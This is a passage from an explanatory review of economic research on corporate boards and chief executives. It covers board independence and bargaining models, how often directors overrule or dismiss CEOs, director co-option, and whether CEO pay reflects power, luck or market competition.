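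Directors would prefer to keep their current independence, but they give up some of it more readily than they grant the chief executive more pay. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) explains why. Directors regard their present level of independence as about right, and a small move away from the best level does very little harm, just as one step from the top of a rounded hill loses almost no height. A pay rise, however, costs the company its full amount from the first dollar.

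The 1998 model has only one round of bargaining, but real boards fill vacancies every few years. If the directors on the board after one concession also consider their level of independence about right, the next concession will seem just as small. A board could lose much of its independence this way without ever making a concession that seemed large at the time.

A chief executive can also be hard to replace for reasons other than talent. In a later version of the model, in *Trends in Corporate Governance*, Hermalin (2003) points out that an early dismissal forces the company to choose from a weaker pool of successors or appoint a caretaker, and disrupts the business in the meantime. These problems count in the chief executive's favor. So would the loss of employees, and most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after its board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

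### A simplified example

This example simplifies Hermalin's calculation and uses invented numbers. Let μ be the board's estimate of how much more the company would earn under its present chief executive than under a replacement. Let s be the standard deviation of the board's revised estimate after monitoring, which measures how much monitoring could change the estimate.

A board that doesn't monitor keeps the chief executive and expects to gain μ. A board that monitors gets a revised estimate, which may be higher or lower. If it is still above zero, the board keeps the chief executive. If it is below zero, the board appoints the replacement and avoids the loss. The value of monitoring is the average loss that the board avoids in this way:

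value of monitoring = s·φ(μ/s) − μ·Φ(−μ/s)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve, the familiar bell shape, at a given point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point. Φ(−μ/s) is therefore the chance that monitoring leads to a dismissal. With s = 1 and a monitoring cost of 0.05, the results are:

| Estimated advantage (μ) | Chance that monitoring leads to dismissal | Value of monitoring | Worth a cost of 0.05? |
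|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 | Yes |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | Yes |
| 2 | 2% | 0.0085 | No |

The board stops checking once the chief executive's estimated advantage passes about 1.25, because it has worked out that it would almost certainly keep this person whatever it found. This happens without the board befriending the chief executive or forgetting its duty.

Monitoring is also less valuable when the board has little left to learn about the chief executive. If μ stays at 1 but s falls to 0.5, the value of monitoring drops from 0.083 to about 0.004. A long-serving chief executive may therefore escape scrutiny because the directors feel sure of their estimate of the executive's ability, even if that estimate has not risen.

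In the calculation, directors' independence is the weight they give to the company's earnings relative to their own time and comfort. If friendlier directors gave earnings half the weight, they would treat the 0.083 as about 0.04 and would not scrutinize the middle chief executive either. In Hermalin's full version, the board chooses how hard to look, not just whether to look, so its scrutiny declines gradually as μ rises.

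The same reasoning applies to hiring. A board that expects to monitor its chief executive gains from uncertainty about a candidate, because it can keep one who turns out well and dismiss one who doesn't. Directors know less about outside candidates than internal ones, so Hermalin concludes that an internal candidate has to look strictly better than an outsider to get the job, and that the required gap grows with the board's independence.

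### When skipping the check is a mistake

Shareholders in an ordinary company may be content with this, because they keep a chief executive who earns them money and the directors don't waste effort on an inquiry that would probably change nothing. If the board is wrong, the company has a few mediocre years and the results eventually show the mistake.

The calculation fails if a rare bad decision causes a far larger loss than the model includes. Suppose the strongest chief executive in the table has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a decision that loses 100 units, and a monitoring board would stop it. This raises the value of monitoring by 0.1, from 0.0085 to about 0.11, which is more than twice its cost. Hermalin assumes that earnings follow a normal curve centered on the chief executive's ability, where losses that large practically never occur.

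Directors also learn little about this kind of risk from good results. If a careless chief executive causes a disaster once in a hundred years on average, and a careful one once in a thousand, the careless one still has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a disaster, against 99 percent for the careful one. A decade without a disaster would give the directors almost no evidence about the danger, but it would still increase the chief executive's bargaining power for other reasons, such as profits.

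If the loss falls mainly on people outside the company, a board that considers only shareholders' returns will ignore it, and from the shareholders' point of view the board may be right to stop monitoring. The directors of a public benefit corporation are supposed to take it into account.

More monitoring would help only if the directors could recognize the dangerous decision. In Hermalin's model, monitoring improves the board's estimate of the chief executive's ability but doesn't involve inspecting decisions. Adams and colleagues doubt that boards can directly detect even plain misconduct by managers, and think boards depend on outside auditors, regulators and sometimes journalists to uncover it.

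### Why a strict board may learn less

Directors might also accept less independence to get better information. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) starts from the fact that a board both advises and monitors the chief executive. Suppose a chief executive suspects that an acquisition is going badly. If they tell the board, a director who has been through a similar deal may be able to help. But the directors will then also know enough to monitor more closely, and perhaps to take over the decision. Because speaking openly is riskier with a stricter board, such a board may hear less and give worse advice, and shareholders can then do better with a friendlier one.

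The argument is strongest where directors have no source of information besides the chief executive and their advice is valuable. It is weaker on subjects like the accounts, where an auditor reports to them separately. The chief executive's openness also does little good if the directors don't act on what they hear, as happened at Enron.

*Advising and Monitoring CEOs* (Baldenius, Melumad and Meng, 2010) presents a model in which a powerful chief executive may choose more monitors for the board than shareholders would. Monitors try to uncover what the chief executive knows, while advisers look for new information about an investment. The chief executive wants to invest more than is good for shareholders. A board full of advisers often has information of its own, which gives it good reason to make the investment decision itself. A board full of monitors has less to contribute, so it is more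 likely to leave the decision to the chief executive, though it watches more closely. A chief executive with a strong taste for expansion may prefer that closer monitoring to losing the decision.

If so, a reform that pushes boards toward monitoring would do harm where the chief executive's interests differ most from the owners'. Baldenius and colleagues add that a chief executive can gain real authority by choosing projects so complex that the directors can't follow them. Under some conditions, shareholders can discourage this by committing in advance to a board made up mostly of advisers.

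A strong board can also discourage a chief executive's effort. Adams and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of a 2003 model by Almazan and Suarez. The chief executive can make a personally demanding effort that makes the company's strategy more likely to succeed. Later, an opportunity may arise that only a new chief executive could exploit. A strong board can use that opportunity to threaten dismissal and bargain down the incumbent's pay, whether or not he or she made the effort, so the effort isn't worth making. A weak board can make that threat only if the incumbent hasn't made the effort, which gives the incumbent a reason to make it.

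All these models show that a less independent board could serve owners better, but none shows how often it does. That has to be measured in real companies, and simple comparisons between companies are unreliable.

### Why comparing boards can mislead

A company with a large board may earn less than one with a small board and still have the right board size, because its business is complicated and it needs many kinds of expertise. Adams and colleagues draw this case as two curves, one for each company, showing how profit varies with board size. Each company is at the top of its own curve, so the less profitable one would do even worse with a smaller board. Comparing the two companies' profits therefore doesn't show what either would earn with a different board.

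Research on boards has a problem of endogeneity. A company's situation and its chief executive shape its board, so a correlation between a type of board and an outcome may not mean that the board caused the outcome. Directors' decisions also affect the company's results, which in turn affect who becomes a director next.

In the bargaining model, an outstanding chief executive produces good results and uses them to get a friendly board, while poor results make a company more likely to add independent directors. A study comparing these companies could therefore find friendly boards at the more successful ones, even if independent directors improve every company they join. This may be why researchers have found no general relationship between board composition and company performance. It may also be that composition makes no difference, and a simple comparison can't distinguish between these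 explanations.

Researchers could also find opposite correlations between chief executives' pay and board strictness, both correct, depending on whether they compare companies at one time or follow them over the years. Hermalin argues that a lax board may be more eager to hire a star, because it doesn't plan to supervise closely, and stars are expensive. At any one time, then, the highest-paid chief executives could work under the laxest boards. But if all boards grow stricter over the years, chief executives will want more money for harder work and less job security, so pay will rise along with strictness.

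In their 2003 survey, Hermalin and Weisbach warn that this matters for regulation. Companies with larger boards tend to be less profitable. If size is the cause, limiting it could help, but if some other factor causes both, a limit would be useless at best. Adams and colleagues go further, arguing that there is some reason to presume that an arrangement that looks bad is the best one available, because competition tends to eliminate companies that ignore obvious improvements. They concede that arrangements that survive competition need not be optimal. The presumption also seems weak for boards, because the chief executive helps choose the directors and may keep the job for years at a mediocre company.

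### What happened to boards over chief executives' careers

In their survey, Hermalin and Weisbach listed eight testable predictions of the bargaining model and found strong evidence for five, including that a board's independence declines during a chief executive's tenure. They were judging their own model, though, and other researchers' results on tenure were mixed. Adams and colleagues report that Boone and colleagues (2007) found that boards were less independent where the chief executive had served longer or owned more shares, while Baker and Gompers (2003) found no significant relationship between independence and tenure.

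Graham, Kim and Leary ran a much larger test in *CEO Power and Board Dynamics* (2017). They collected the names of directors and officers from Moody's manuals and later databases for companies on the New York and American stock exchanges between 1918 and 2011, excluding finance, transportation and utilities. Their data cover 87,734 company-years and more than 15,000 chief executives. They published a later version as *CEO-Board Dynamics* (2020).

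The long record makes it possible to compare a company with itself under several chief executives. This controls for permanent differences between companies, such as an industry that always needs insiders on the board. It also helps separate the effect of a chief executive's tenure from the general trend toward independent boards. But it doesn't account for every other change at a company while the same person runs it.

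About a third of the board changed when a new chief executive took over. On average 3.6 directors left, often including the outgoing chief executive. About 2.6 of those who left were dependent directors and one was independent, while about 2.5 dependent directors and one independent director joined. The board's independence rose slightly but significantly that year, when the new chief executive had little bargaining power. Independence then declined with each further year the chief executive stayed in office, while the chief executive's pay and chance of also chairing the board rose.

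That decline alone wouldn't prove that bargaining caused it, since directors might grow comfortable with anyone they have known for years. The differences between cases are more persuasive, because comfort alone wouldn't obviously produce them. Independence fell faster after strong results, and more slowly when the chief executive's ability was still uncertain. It also fell more slowly during recessions and after activist investors had targeted the company, when a chief executive has less power.

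Graham and colleagues also found that a board's level of independence tends to persist over the long term, which Hermalin and Weisbach had predicted but nobody had tested by 2003. On average, companies that began with mostly independent or mostly dependent boards still had the same kind 30 years later. Hermalin and Weisbach's model explains this by how chief executives bargain. A strong one bargains for a weak board, and after that chief executive leaves, the successor inherits the board and so starts from a stronger position.

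These results depend on a loose measure of independence. Graham and colleagues counted directors as independent unless they were current or former officers of the company or shared the chief executive's surname. Their sources didn't record business ties, so a company's banker or lawyer would usually count as independent. This probably helps explain why they put the share of independent directors at about 50 percent from the 1930s to the 1970s, far above Gordon's figure of about 20 percent for large companies in 1950. They also couldn't tell whether chief executives bargained for outside directors who were friendly to them, so they may have missed part of what boards conceded.

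After the reforms of 2002 and 2003, board independence no longer declined with a chief executive's tenure, but long-serving chief executives became more likely to be promoted to board chair. Boards apparently replaced a concession the rules now prevented with one they still allowed. Graham and colleagues conclude that the net benefit of the regulation appears muted.

Graham and colleagues studied chief executives who died in office or left because of serious illness, since such departures seldom have anything to do with the company's performance. They measured power by long tenure, chairing the board and having founded the company. Over the five days around the announcement, share returns were about 3 percentage points higher when the departing chief executive was powerful than when he or she was not. This is the hardest finding to reconcile with a purely benign view of the bargain, because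 investors should have marked the shares down if powerful chief executives had earned their power by being exceptionally able.

Some investors may have been hoping for a takeover that a founder would have blocked, but the power to block one would itself be a sign of entrenchment, meaning protection from removal that doesn't depend on performance. Graham and colleagues also found that powerful chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs after poor results. A concession can be sensible when a board makes it and harmful later. The chief executive's ability may fade, or the company may need someone different, while the directors who joined in the good years are still on the board.

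## How often do boards overrule or dismiss a chief executive?

Directors can resist a chief executive by asking for more information, voting down a proposal or, at the extreme, dismissing the person. Votes against the chief executive are very rare in the one set of boardroom records that researchers have counted systematically. Openly acknowledged dismissals are also rare. Departures after poor results are much more common, but researchers disagree about how many of them the board caused.

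### What the minutes record

Companies keep their board minutes private, so most researchers either infer what directors do from who they are or ask them afterwards. *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) uses complete minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the state owned a large stake. Their 2011 working paper gives the details. The minutes covered one year at each company between 2007 and 2009, and ran to 4,758 pages on 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. Schwartz-Ziv read them all and sorted 2,459 decisions and updates by subject and by what the directors did.

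| What directors did | How often, averaged across companies |
|---|---|
| Asked for more information or a later update | 8% of items |
| Took an initiative, such as amending a proposal or writing their own policy | 8.1% of items |
| Had more than one option to choose from | 1% of decisions |
| Voted at least partly against the chief executive's proposal | 2.5% of decisions |
| Voted outright against it | 0.9% of decisions |
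| Failed to vote unanimously | 3.3% of decisions |

In 63 percent of meetings, these directors asked for information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal at least once. Companies varied widely, with directors asking for more information on 1 percent of items at one company and 21 percent at another.

Directors were most active on audits, contracts and staff matters. They departed from the chief executive's proposal in 4.5 percent of decisions on personnel and benefits, but in only 1 percent of decisions on the business itself. About 1 percent of the items concerned strategy. When one company lost a major strategic partner, the chief executive kept the board informed of the negotiations for a replacement, made the choice and announced it as an update. The directors' only decision was to approve the legal papers two meetings later.

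Directors describe their work differently from what was found on the Israeli boards. Adams and colleagues cite a survey, mostly of European and Canadian directors, in which 75 percent said they set strategy, policy or the company's overall direction. Only 26 percent named succession or the hiring and firing of top managers as part of the job. The Israeli boards may have been unusual, or directors may count listening to a strategy presentation as setting strategy.

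Votes also miss much of the disagreement. At two of the Israeli companies, directors thought the chief executive's proposed budget was far too high. One board sent it back and demanded large cuts. At the other company, the chief executive replied that interfering with the budget would come close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved it. That vote counted as agreement with the chief executive, although the directors had given way.

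Requests for information could also lead a board to examine a proposal more closely, even if it still approved it. Two large companies asked their boards to approve costly early retirement plans. At one, a director asked about costs, and the chief executive gave a total without explaining what it included. The board approved the plan almost at once. At the other, the directors received detailed costs but also asked which employees would qualify and whom the company would hire instead. They approved the plan at the next meeting, after they had the answers.

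Government ministers appoint the directors of these state-owned companies, and the law bars the chief executive from sitting on the board. The directors did not owe their seats to the chief executive, yet they approved nearly every proposal. A chief executive's influence over appointments therefore can't be the only reason that boards approve most proposals. The chief executive attended virtually every meeting, and the directors usually had only one proposal to consider, which may have been enough to secure their approval. Many of the proposals may also have been good.

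However, the directors had little personal reason to be strict. They earned $185 to $350 a meeting, and their reappointment didn't depend on their performance or the company's. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active. A sample of eleven companies in one small country can't show how often American boards vote no, although the pattern matches what Mace heard from American directors decades earlier. The minutes also omit private conversations, in which a chief executive might learn that a proposal would fail and drop it.

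### Was the chief executive pushed?

Four of the eleven companies replaced their chief executive during the year or were in the process of doing so. In at least two cases, the board had forced the chief executive out, but the departure could have looked voluntary to the public. In one of them, the young chief executive was good at starting projects and finding money for them, but poor at daily management and at dealing with employees. The operating figures got so bad that the chief executive stopped reporting them to the board. After many months, the directors agreed that they had the wrong person, and some of them told the chief executive, who found a good job elsewhere. The company announced the move and thanked the chief executive for a significant contribution.

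Researchers with a large sample rarely have board minutes, so they need a rule for telling forced departures from voluntary ones. Under a common rule, which the economist Robert Parrino devised in 1997, a departure counts as forced if the press reports that the board fired the chief executive or pushed them out. Other departures of chief executives under 60 also count as forced if the announcement gives no innocent reason, such as death, illness or a new job, or if it reports a retirement with less than about six months' notice.

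Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) used a cruder rule in *Co-opted Boards*, treating a departure as forced if the chief executive was under 60. They acknowledged that this was approximate, but defended it because companies often tell the press that forced departures were voluntary. The rule would have classed the young Israeli chief executive correctly, whereas Parrino's would probably have missed the case because of the new job. But the age rule also counts a 50-year-old who leaves for a better job as dismissed and a fired 61-year-old as retired.

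Estimates of the share of chief executive departures that were forced depend heavily on the evidence used. According to Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, a count based on companies' own press releases found 4 percent for the S&P 500, while one based on *Wall Street Journal* reports found 16 percent for large listed companies.

Forced departures are rarer still as a share of all chief executives in office. Coles and colleagues found a rate of 2.5 percent a year among S&P 1500 companies between 1996 and 2010, and cite comparable studies that found 1.9 and 3 percent. The average was also about 3 percent for listed North American companies between 1995 and 2019. Adams and colleagues cite evidence that the chance of dismissal rose between 1971 and 1994, and later research with similar findings.

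Undercounting may be worse for some boards than for others, which would distort comparisons between them. A board on good terms with its chief executive may be more willing to arrange a dignified exit, such as a new job or an early retirement. It would then appear to dismiss fewer chief executives than a hostile board, even if it removed just as many.

Jenter and Lewellen (2021), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, estimated how many CEO departures would not have happened if the company had performed well, without classifying each one as forced or voluntary. To take invented numbers, suppose that 12 in 100 chief executives leave in an average year, but only 7 in 100 leave when results are good. The 7 would have left anyway, for reasons such as age or health, and poor performance accounts for the other 5.

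Jenter and Lewellen used this method to estimate that poor performance caused 38 to 55 percent of all departures, more than twice the share usually classified as forced in counts based on press reports. If about 2 percent of chief executives are forced out each year, and they make up about a sixth of all departures, then about 5 or 6 percent would leave each year because of poor performance. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different samples.

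The estimate is probably more accurate than the press-based figure about how much poor results endanger a chief executive's job. It is less clear how well it measures dismissals by boards. A chief executive may leave a struggling company because the work has become miserable or the share options worthless, without any director suggesting it. The estimate also leaves out anyone whom a board dismissed for a reason unrelated to results. Boards therefore probably force a larger share of departures than the press-based figure, but that share could be well below 55 percent.

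### Why are dismissals so rare?

A low dismissal rate doesn't by itself show that boards are lenient, because most chief executives might deserve to stay. The finance economist Lucian Taylor made this point in The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011), saying that about 2 percent of Fortune 500 chief executives are dismissed each year but that nobody had a benchmark for judging whether that was too few.

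As a benchmark, Taylor (2010), in *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, modeled what a board would do if it followed the evidence. As in the bargaining model, the board uses each year's results to revise its estimate of the chief executive's ability, and compares the chief executive with a likely replacement. If a change cost nothing, the board would make it whenever the replacement looked better. Taylor calculated that the average board in the model would have to see a change as costing at least $200 million to dismiss chief executives as rarely as real boards do.

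Part of the $200 million could be a real cost to shareholders, such as severance pay. The rest is entrenchment, meaning that directors avoid dismissing a chief executive even when shareholders would gain, because they find it unpleasant or bad for themselves. A real cost reduces profits around the time of a change of chief executive, whereas entrenchment only makes changes rarer. Taylor concluded from this difference that entrenchment accounts for most of the $200 million. He estimated that shareholder value would rise by 3 percent if boards stopped behaving as if they faced this cost and nothing else changed.

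Something else probably would change, since chief executives with less secure jobs may make less effort and want more pay.

Taylor's $200 million estimate is better evidence that boards are reluctant to dismiss chief executives than of how reluctant they are, because the model's measure of entrenchment partly reflects whatever else the model can't explain. If a third of the chief executives whom boards removed were recorded as voluntary departures, for example, boards would be less reluctant than they seem, and the model would need a smaller cost to match their behavior. Jenter and Lewellen also found that boards seem to learn about ability more slowly than models of this kind predict. A board that learns slowly will keep a weak chief executive for longer, even if its directors have no personal objection to dismissal. Neither problem makes the reluctance disappear, and directors said in interviews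 that they hated to confront the chief executive.

### Which directors respond to poor results?

Researchers seldom compare raw dismissal rates, because some boards may have better chief executives than others. They usually measure turnover-performance sensitivity, which is how much the chance of a departure rises when the company does badly. In an early study of this kind, published in 1988, Michael Weisbach found that departures were more sensitive to performance at companies with more outside directors. For years, this was among the main evidence that outside directors made a difference.

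Coles and colleagues suspected that formal independence was the wrong thing to measure. They instead measured the share of co-opted directors on each board:

co-option = directors who joined under the current chief executive ÷ all directors

Co-option is the share of a board's directors who joined under the current chief executive, so a ten-member board with four such directors has a co-option of 0.4. The measure includes independent directors because they too may feel beholden to that chief executive. In S&P 1500 companies between 1996 and 2010, average co-option was 0.47. Independent directors held 69 percent of the seats, but about half of these directors had joined under the chief executive they were supervising.

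Coles and colleagues then compared each company with itself over time. They measured performance as the company's share return over the previous year minus the market return. The table converts their results into the effect of a return 10 percentage points lower.

| Co-option | Approximate rise in the chance of a forced departure |
|---|---|
| 0.47 (average) | 13% |
| 0.79 (one standard deviation higher) | 5% |
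| 1 (every director joined under this chief executive) | 1% |

These are proportional increases, so a 13 percent rise would take a chief executive's chance of losing the job from 2.5 percent to about 2.8 percent. A moderately bad year therefore made only a small difference on an average board and almost none on a fully co-opted one.

Once Coles and colleagues accounted for co-option, meaning the appointment of directors after the chief executive took office, the share of independent directors had no significant effect on how strongly chief executive turnover responded to poor results. Independent directors who joined under the chief executive behaved much like other co-opted directors. Turnover responded more strongly to poor results on boards with more independent directors who were there before the chief executive. This is slightly surprising, since those directors had hired the chief executive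 and might have wanted to defend their choice.

Co-option rises with a chief executive's time in office, so tenure might explain some of the result. A board that has watched someone for twelve years has good reason to read less into one bad year than a board that has watched for two, whoever appointed the directors. Coles and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only the part of co-option that tenure couldn't explain. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure reduced the sensitivity of dismissal to performance by a little under a third, instead of nearly two-thirds, partly because this measure varies less. The smaller figure is less well known, but it is a safer guide to the effect of co-option itself.

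Forced departures had less to do with poor returns at higher levels of co-option, but they weren't necessarily rarer. When returns were ordinary, forced departures were more common when co-option was higher. That may be an artifact of comparing each company with itself, because co-option tends to be highest at the end of a chief executive's time in office, just before the departure. It could also reflect the age rule, which counts anyone who leaves voluntarily before 60 as dismissed.

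### A test from the exchange rules

All these comparisons have an endogeneity problem, since chief executives who get friendly boards may differ from those who don't. Researchers could address this using the stock exchanges' independence rules, which forced some companies to change their boards while others already complied.

Lixiong Guo and Ronald Masulis used the rules this way in *Board Structure and Monitoring* (2015). They found that forced CEO departures became more sensitive to performance at companies that had to add independent directors or create a fully independent nominating committee, compared with companies that already met the requirements. The nominating committee had an effect even where the board already had an independent majority, and the effect was larger where the chief executive had been sitting on the committee.

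Coles and colleagues used the same rules and reached a less hopeful conclusion. Companies that had too few independent directors appointed new ones, who counted as co-opted because they joined under the sitting chief executive. Coles and colleagues used this increase in co-option, which the chief executive hadn't sought, to test whether co-option itself weakened supervision. They report results broadly in line with their earlier ones.

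So Guo and Masulis count the same new directors as a gain in independence, while Coles and colleagues count them as a gain in co-option. The finding on nominating committees suggests how both could be partly right. Coles and colleagues can't observe a chief executive's influence over an appointment, so they infer it from the director's arrival date. A director who joins during a chief executive's tenure may owe that person little if an independent committee chooses the candidates, but the director's formal independence probably means less if the committee waits for the chief executive to suggest a name.

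This also helps explain why independence mattered in Weisbach's study and in Guo and Masulis's, but not in Coles and colleagues'. Weisbach studied a period when many boards still had few outside directors, and Guo and Masulis studied companies that the rules had forced to change their boards. By the years Coles and colleagues studied, most boards already had an independent majority, and adding one more independent director to seven may not do much. Adding independent directors seems to help boards that have few of them, but once most directors are independent, who picked them matters more.

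### Reacting to returns, and to anything else

Researchers generally consider a board vigilant if its decisions to dismiss a chief executive depend strongly on performance. Fisman, Khurana and colleagues question this in *Governance and CEO Turnover* (2014), because share prices often fall for reasons a chief executive can't control. As a parallel, they cite research finding that voters in oil-producing American states tend to re-elect the governor when the oil price rises and remove the governor when it falls.

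In one model, directors face one penalty for opposing the chief executive and another for defying shareholders. The first penalty helps bad chief executives keep their jobs, while the second can lead a board to fire a good one if shareholders mistake bad luck for incompetence. Protecting the board from shareholders could therefore improve its decisions, even though protecting the chief executive from the board would not.

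Fisman and colleagues tested the idea on dismissals at large American companies between 1994 and 2007. They measured protection from shareholders mainly by the number of defenses a company had against takeovers. Better-protected companies didn't wait for results as bad before firing a chief executive, and the chief executives they kept performed better. If protection merely sheltered bad chief executives, both findings should have been the reverse. The benefit was greatest where the chief executive had little power, either because most directors were independent or because the chief executive was fairly new.

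They don't claim that takeover defenses are good for companies overall, and they cite several studies that found the reverse. The measure is also indirect, since takeover defenses can protect the chief executive as well as the directors. But their argument limits what can be inferred from sensitivity, because a board that fires its chief executive after every bad year would score highly and might still be making poor decisions.

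A more serious limit is that nearly all this research measures how boards react to poor financial results. Directors may also need to act because a chief executive has lied to them, taken a dangerous risk or abandoned the company's stated purpose, even when share returns are excellent. A board that ignored such conduct during a good year would look in the data as if it had sensibly kept a successful chief executive. Dismissing the chief executive would make the board look slightly less vigilant, because it would weaken the statistical link between poor returns and dismissal.

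The Israeli minutes come closest to filling this gap, because they record questions about audits and contracts as well as results. They suggest that directors ask more questions about audits and contracts than about business decisions, but give no evidence that directors would remove a chief executive over the answers. The young chief executive's directors took many months to act, even though the operating figures were so bad that the chief executive stopped reporting them. Dishonesty or danger may not produce any such figures for directors to notice.

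## What do dominant chief executives gain, and what does it cost the company?

A chief executive whose board is reluctant to dismiss them can ask for more money and run the company with less interference. Researchers have studied pay far more, because listed companies must disclose what they pay executives and because directors who agree to everything else the chief executive wants are unlikely to refuse a raise. High pay alone is weak evidence of dominance, though, because a company may also pay a great deal for an exceptionally good chief executive.

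### Pay as a result of power

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried made the best-known case that chief executives largely set their own pay, in *Pay without Performance* (2004). Economists had usually treated pay as a contract that the board designs for the shareholders' benefit. Bebchuk and Fried argued that directors who owe their seats to the chief executive don't really bargain. In their view, the risk of outrage from investors, journalists or politicians holds pay down, so chief executives want pay in forms that outsiders overlook or can't easily value. They called this camouflage. Kaplan (2012), in *Executive Compensation and Corporate Governance in the US*, quotes their conclusion that flawed pay arrangements were "widespread, persistent, and systemic."

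If they are right, chief executives' pay should rise when shareholders are too content to look closely, and rise most where no director has a reason to object. In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) tested both predictions.

### Paying for luck

They started from what a board would do if it were designing pay for the shareholders. Suppose that a company's performance is the sum of three parts:

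performance = a + δ·o + u

Here a is what the chief executive contributes, o is luck that everyone can observe, such as the price of oil, δ is how strongly that luck affects this company, and u is everything else. The board can see performance and the oil price but not a, so it should subtract δ·o from performance and tie pay to the rest. Tying pay to the oil price as well gives the chief executive no extra reason to work hard, because no American executive controls that price, and the company has to pay more to make up for the added risk.

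Bertrand and Mullainathan first used luck alone to predict each company's performance, which isolated the part that luck caused. They then measured how much pay changed with that part. If boards removed luck from pay, that part of performance should have no effect on pay.

"Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?" first examines the 51 largest American oil companies between 1977 and 1994, whose profits depended on the oil price. When Saudi Arabia decided to raise production at the end of 1985, for example, the oil price collapsed and profits fell. The paper then measures luck at 792 large companies between 1984 and 1991, using the average performance of each company's industry and exchange rates, which affect industries differently because they face different foreign competitors.

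| Source of luck | Change in performance | Rise in pay, whatever the cause | Rise in pay if luck was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price | Accounting return up 1 point | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Oil price | Shareholder wealth up 1% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Exchange rates | Accounting return up 1 point | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Exchange rates | Shareholder wealth up 1% | 0.31% | 0.57% |
| Industry average | Accounting return up 1 point | 2.1% | 4.0% |
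| Industry average | Shareholder wealth up 1% | 0.25% | 0.29% |

The figures in the last column suggest that boards rewarded a dollar gained through luck about as much as any other. They are much less precise than the other figures, so they don't show that boards rewarded luck more than effort. The same was true of salary and bonus alone, which directors decide each year and could have corrected for luck, whereas an option automatically gains value in a rising market.

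Bertrand and Mullainathan found no sign of one innocent explanation, that employers have to match rivals' offers because an oil executive is worth more when oil is expensive. Chief executives didn't change jobs more in good years for their industry, and industries with more turnover didn't pay more for luck. Boards' wish to reward executives who foresaw the oil price wouldn't explain the result either, because the test measures what happened to the average oil executive, who by definition didn't foresee it better than the others.

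Their most persuasive evidence comes from comparing companies. Each additional large shareholder on the board (someone other than the chief executive with more than 5 percent of the shares) reduced pay for luck by 23 to 33 percent but hardly changed the reward for performance in general. Large shareholders would have no reason to stop paying for luck if it were good policy. The effect also grew with the chief executive's time in office, which fits the evidence that boards become more compliant. An earlier version of the research, *Do CEOs Set Their Own Pay?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2000), concluded that capture better described poorly governed companies, while the contract theory better described well-governed ones.

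The related claim that boards reward good luck more than they punish bad luck has held up less well. In five of the seventeen years of oil data, pay and the oil price moved in opposite directions, and the oil price fell in all five. Later researchers reported this asymmetry among boards generally, and many economists took it as a sign of capture. Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, counted at least 17 choices that a researcher has to make in such a test, and tried more than 200 combinations. They could reproduce the earlier result, but it disappeared after small changes to the method and in data from 2002 to 2014. They also found no asymmetry at companies with weak governance, including those with many co-opted directors. This removes one argument for capture but doesn't undermine the original finding that boards pay for luck, since a board that raises pay when the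 oil price rises and cuts it when the price falls is still doing so.

### Backdated options

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, which companies normally set at the market price on the day of the grant. Some companies instead backdated the grant to a day in recent weeks when the share price was low. If the price was $30 in April and $50 in June, an option granted in June but dated April was immediately worth at least $20 a share, though it appeared to pay off only if the price rose.

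Erik Lie, a finance professor, found statistical evidence of backdating in *On the Timing of CEO Stock Option Awards* (2005). Share prices tended to fall just before unscheduled grants and rise just after them. The whole market also tended to turn at the right moment, which executives could not have predicted so regularly even if they knew what news was coming from their own companies. Lie inferred that companies had chosen at least some of the dates afterwards. In 2007, he and Randall Heron studied the effect of an August 2002 rule that required companies to report grants within two business days. The pattern became much weaker under the rule, and it disappeared for grants that companies reported within a day.

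This is close to what Bebchuk and Fried meant by camouflage. In *Lucky CEOs and Lucky Directors* (2010), Bebchuk, Yaniv Grinstein and Urs Peyer found that suspiciously well-timed grants were more common where the board lacked an independent majority and where the chief executive had served longer. They found no sign that companies reduced other pay in return. That weakens the defence that companies were paying a normal wage in a form that kept it out of their reported expenses, since options granted at the market price didn't then count as an expense. Outside directors' own grants were also suspiciously well timed, which left them poorly placed to object.

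### Pay as a market price

Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), explain high pay without any failure by boards. They assume that a better chief executive raises a company's value by a slightly larger percentage, whatever its size. One percent of a company worth $100 billion is a hundred times as much money as one percent of a company worth $1 billion, so the largest companies bid most for the best people and get them. With the values they estimate from American data, this competition leads to a simple formula:

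pay = D × (value of a typical large company)^(2/3) × (value of this company)^(1/3)

D is a constant that depends on how talent is distributed. If one company doubles in value and the others don't, the formula predicts that its chief executive's pay will rise by only 26 percent. If all of them double, every company can gain twice as much from a good chief executive, so companies bid more for them and pay doubles too. Between 1980 and 2003, the value of large American companies rose sixfold, and so did chief executives' pay.

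The differences in talent behind these sums are tiny. Gabaix and Landier calculate that if the 250th-ranked company replaced its chief executive with the best one in the country for a year, at no extra salary, its value of $25 billion would rise by 0.016 percent, or about $4 million. The best chief executive still earns more than six times as much as the 250th, because the same small advantage in talent adds much more value at a much bigger company.

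Gabaix and Landier's theory also passed a test on data they hadn't used to build it. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat (2013), in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, found that the average value of large companies fell by 17 percent between 2007 and 2009, while their chief executives' pay fell by 28 percent. Over the next two years, value rose by 19 percent and pay by 22 percent. The test isn't decisive, as they acknowledge, because a chief executive who fears outrage would also take less in a crash. But Bebchuk and Fried's theory doesn't predict how much less, so almost any fall would be consistent with it.

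Kaplan also found that by 2012 chief executives earned about as much relative to other highly paid groups as they had in the early 1990s. Their pay as a share of company value was about the same as in the late 1970s and lower than before the 1960s. If pay rose as fast in the other highly paid groups, whose members had no board to dominate, something other than boards was probably raising it.

### What each account explains badly

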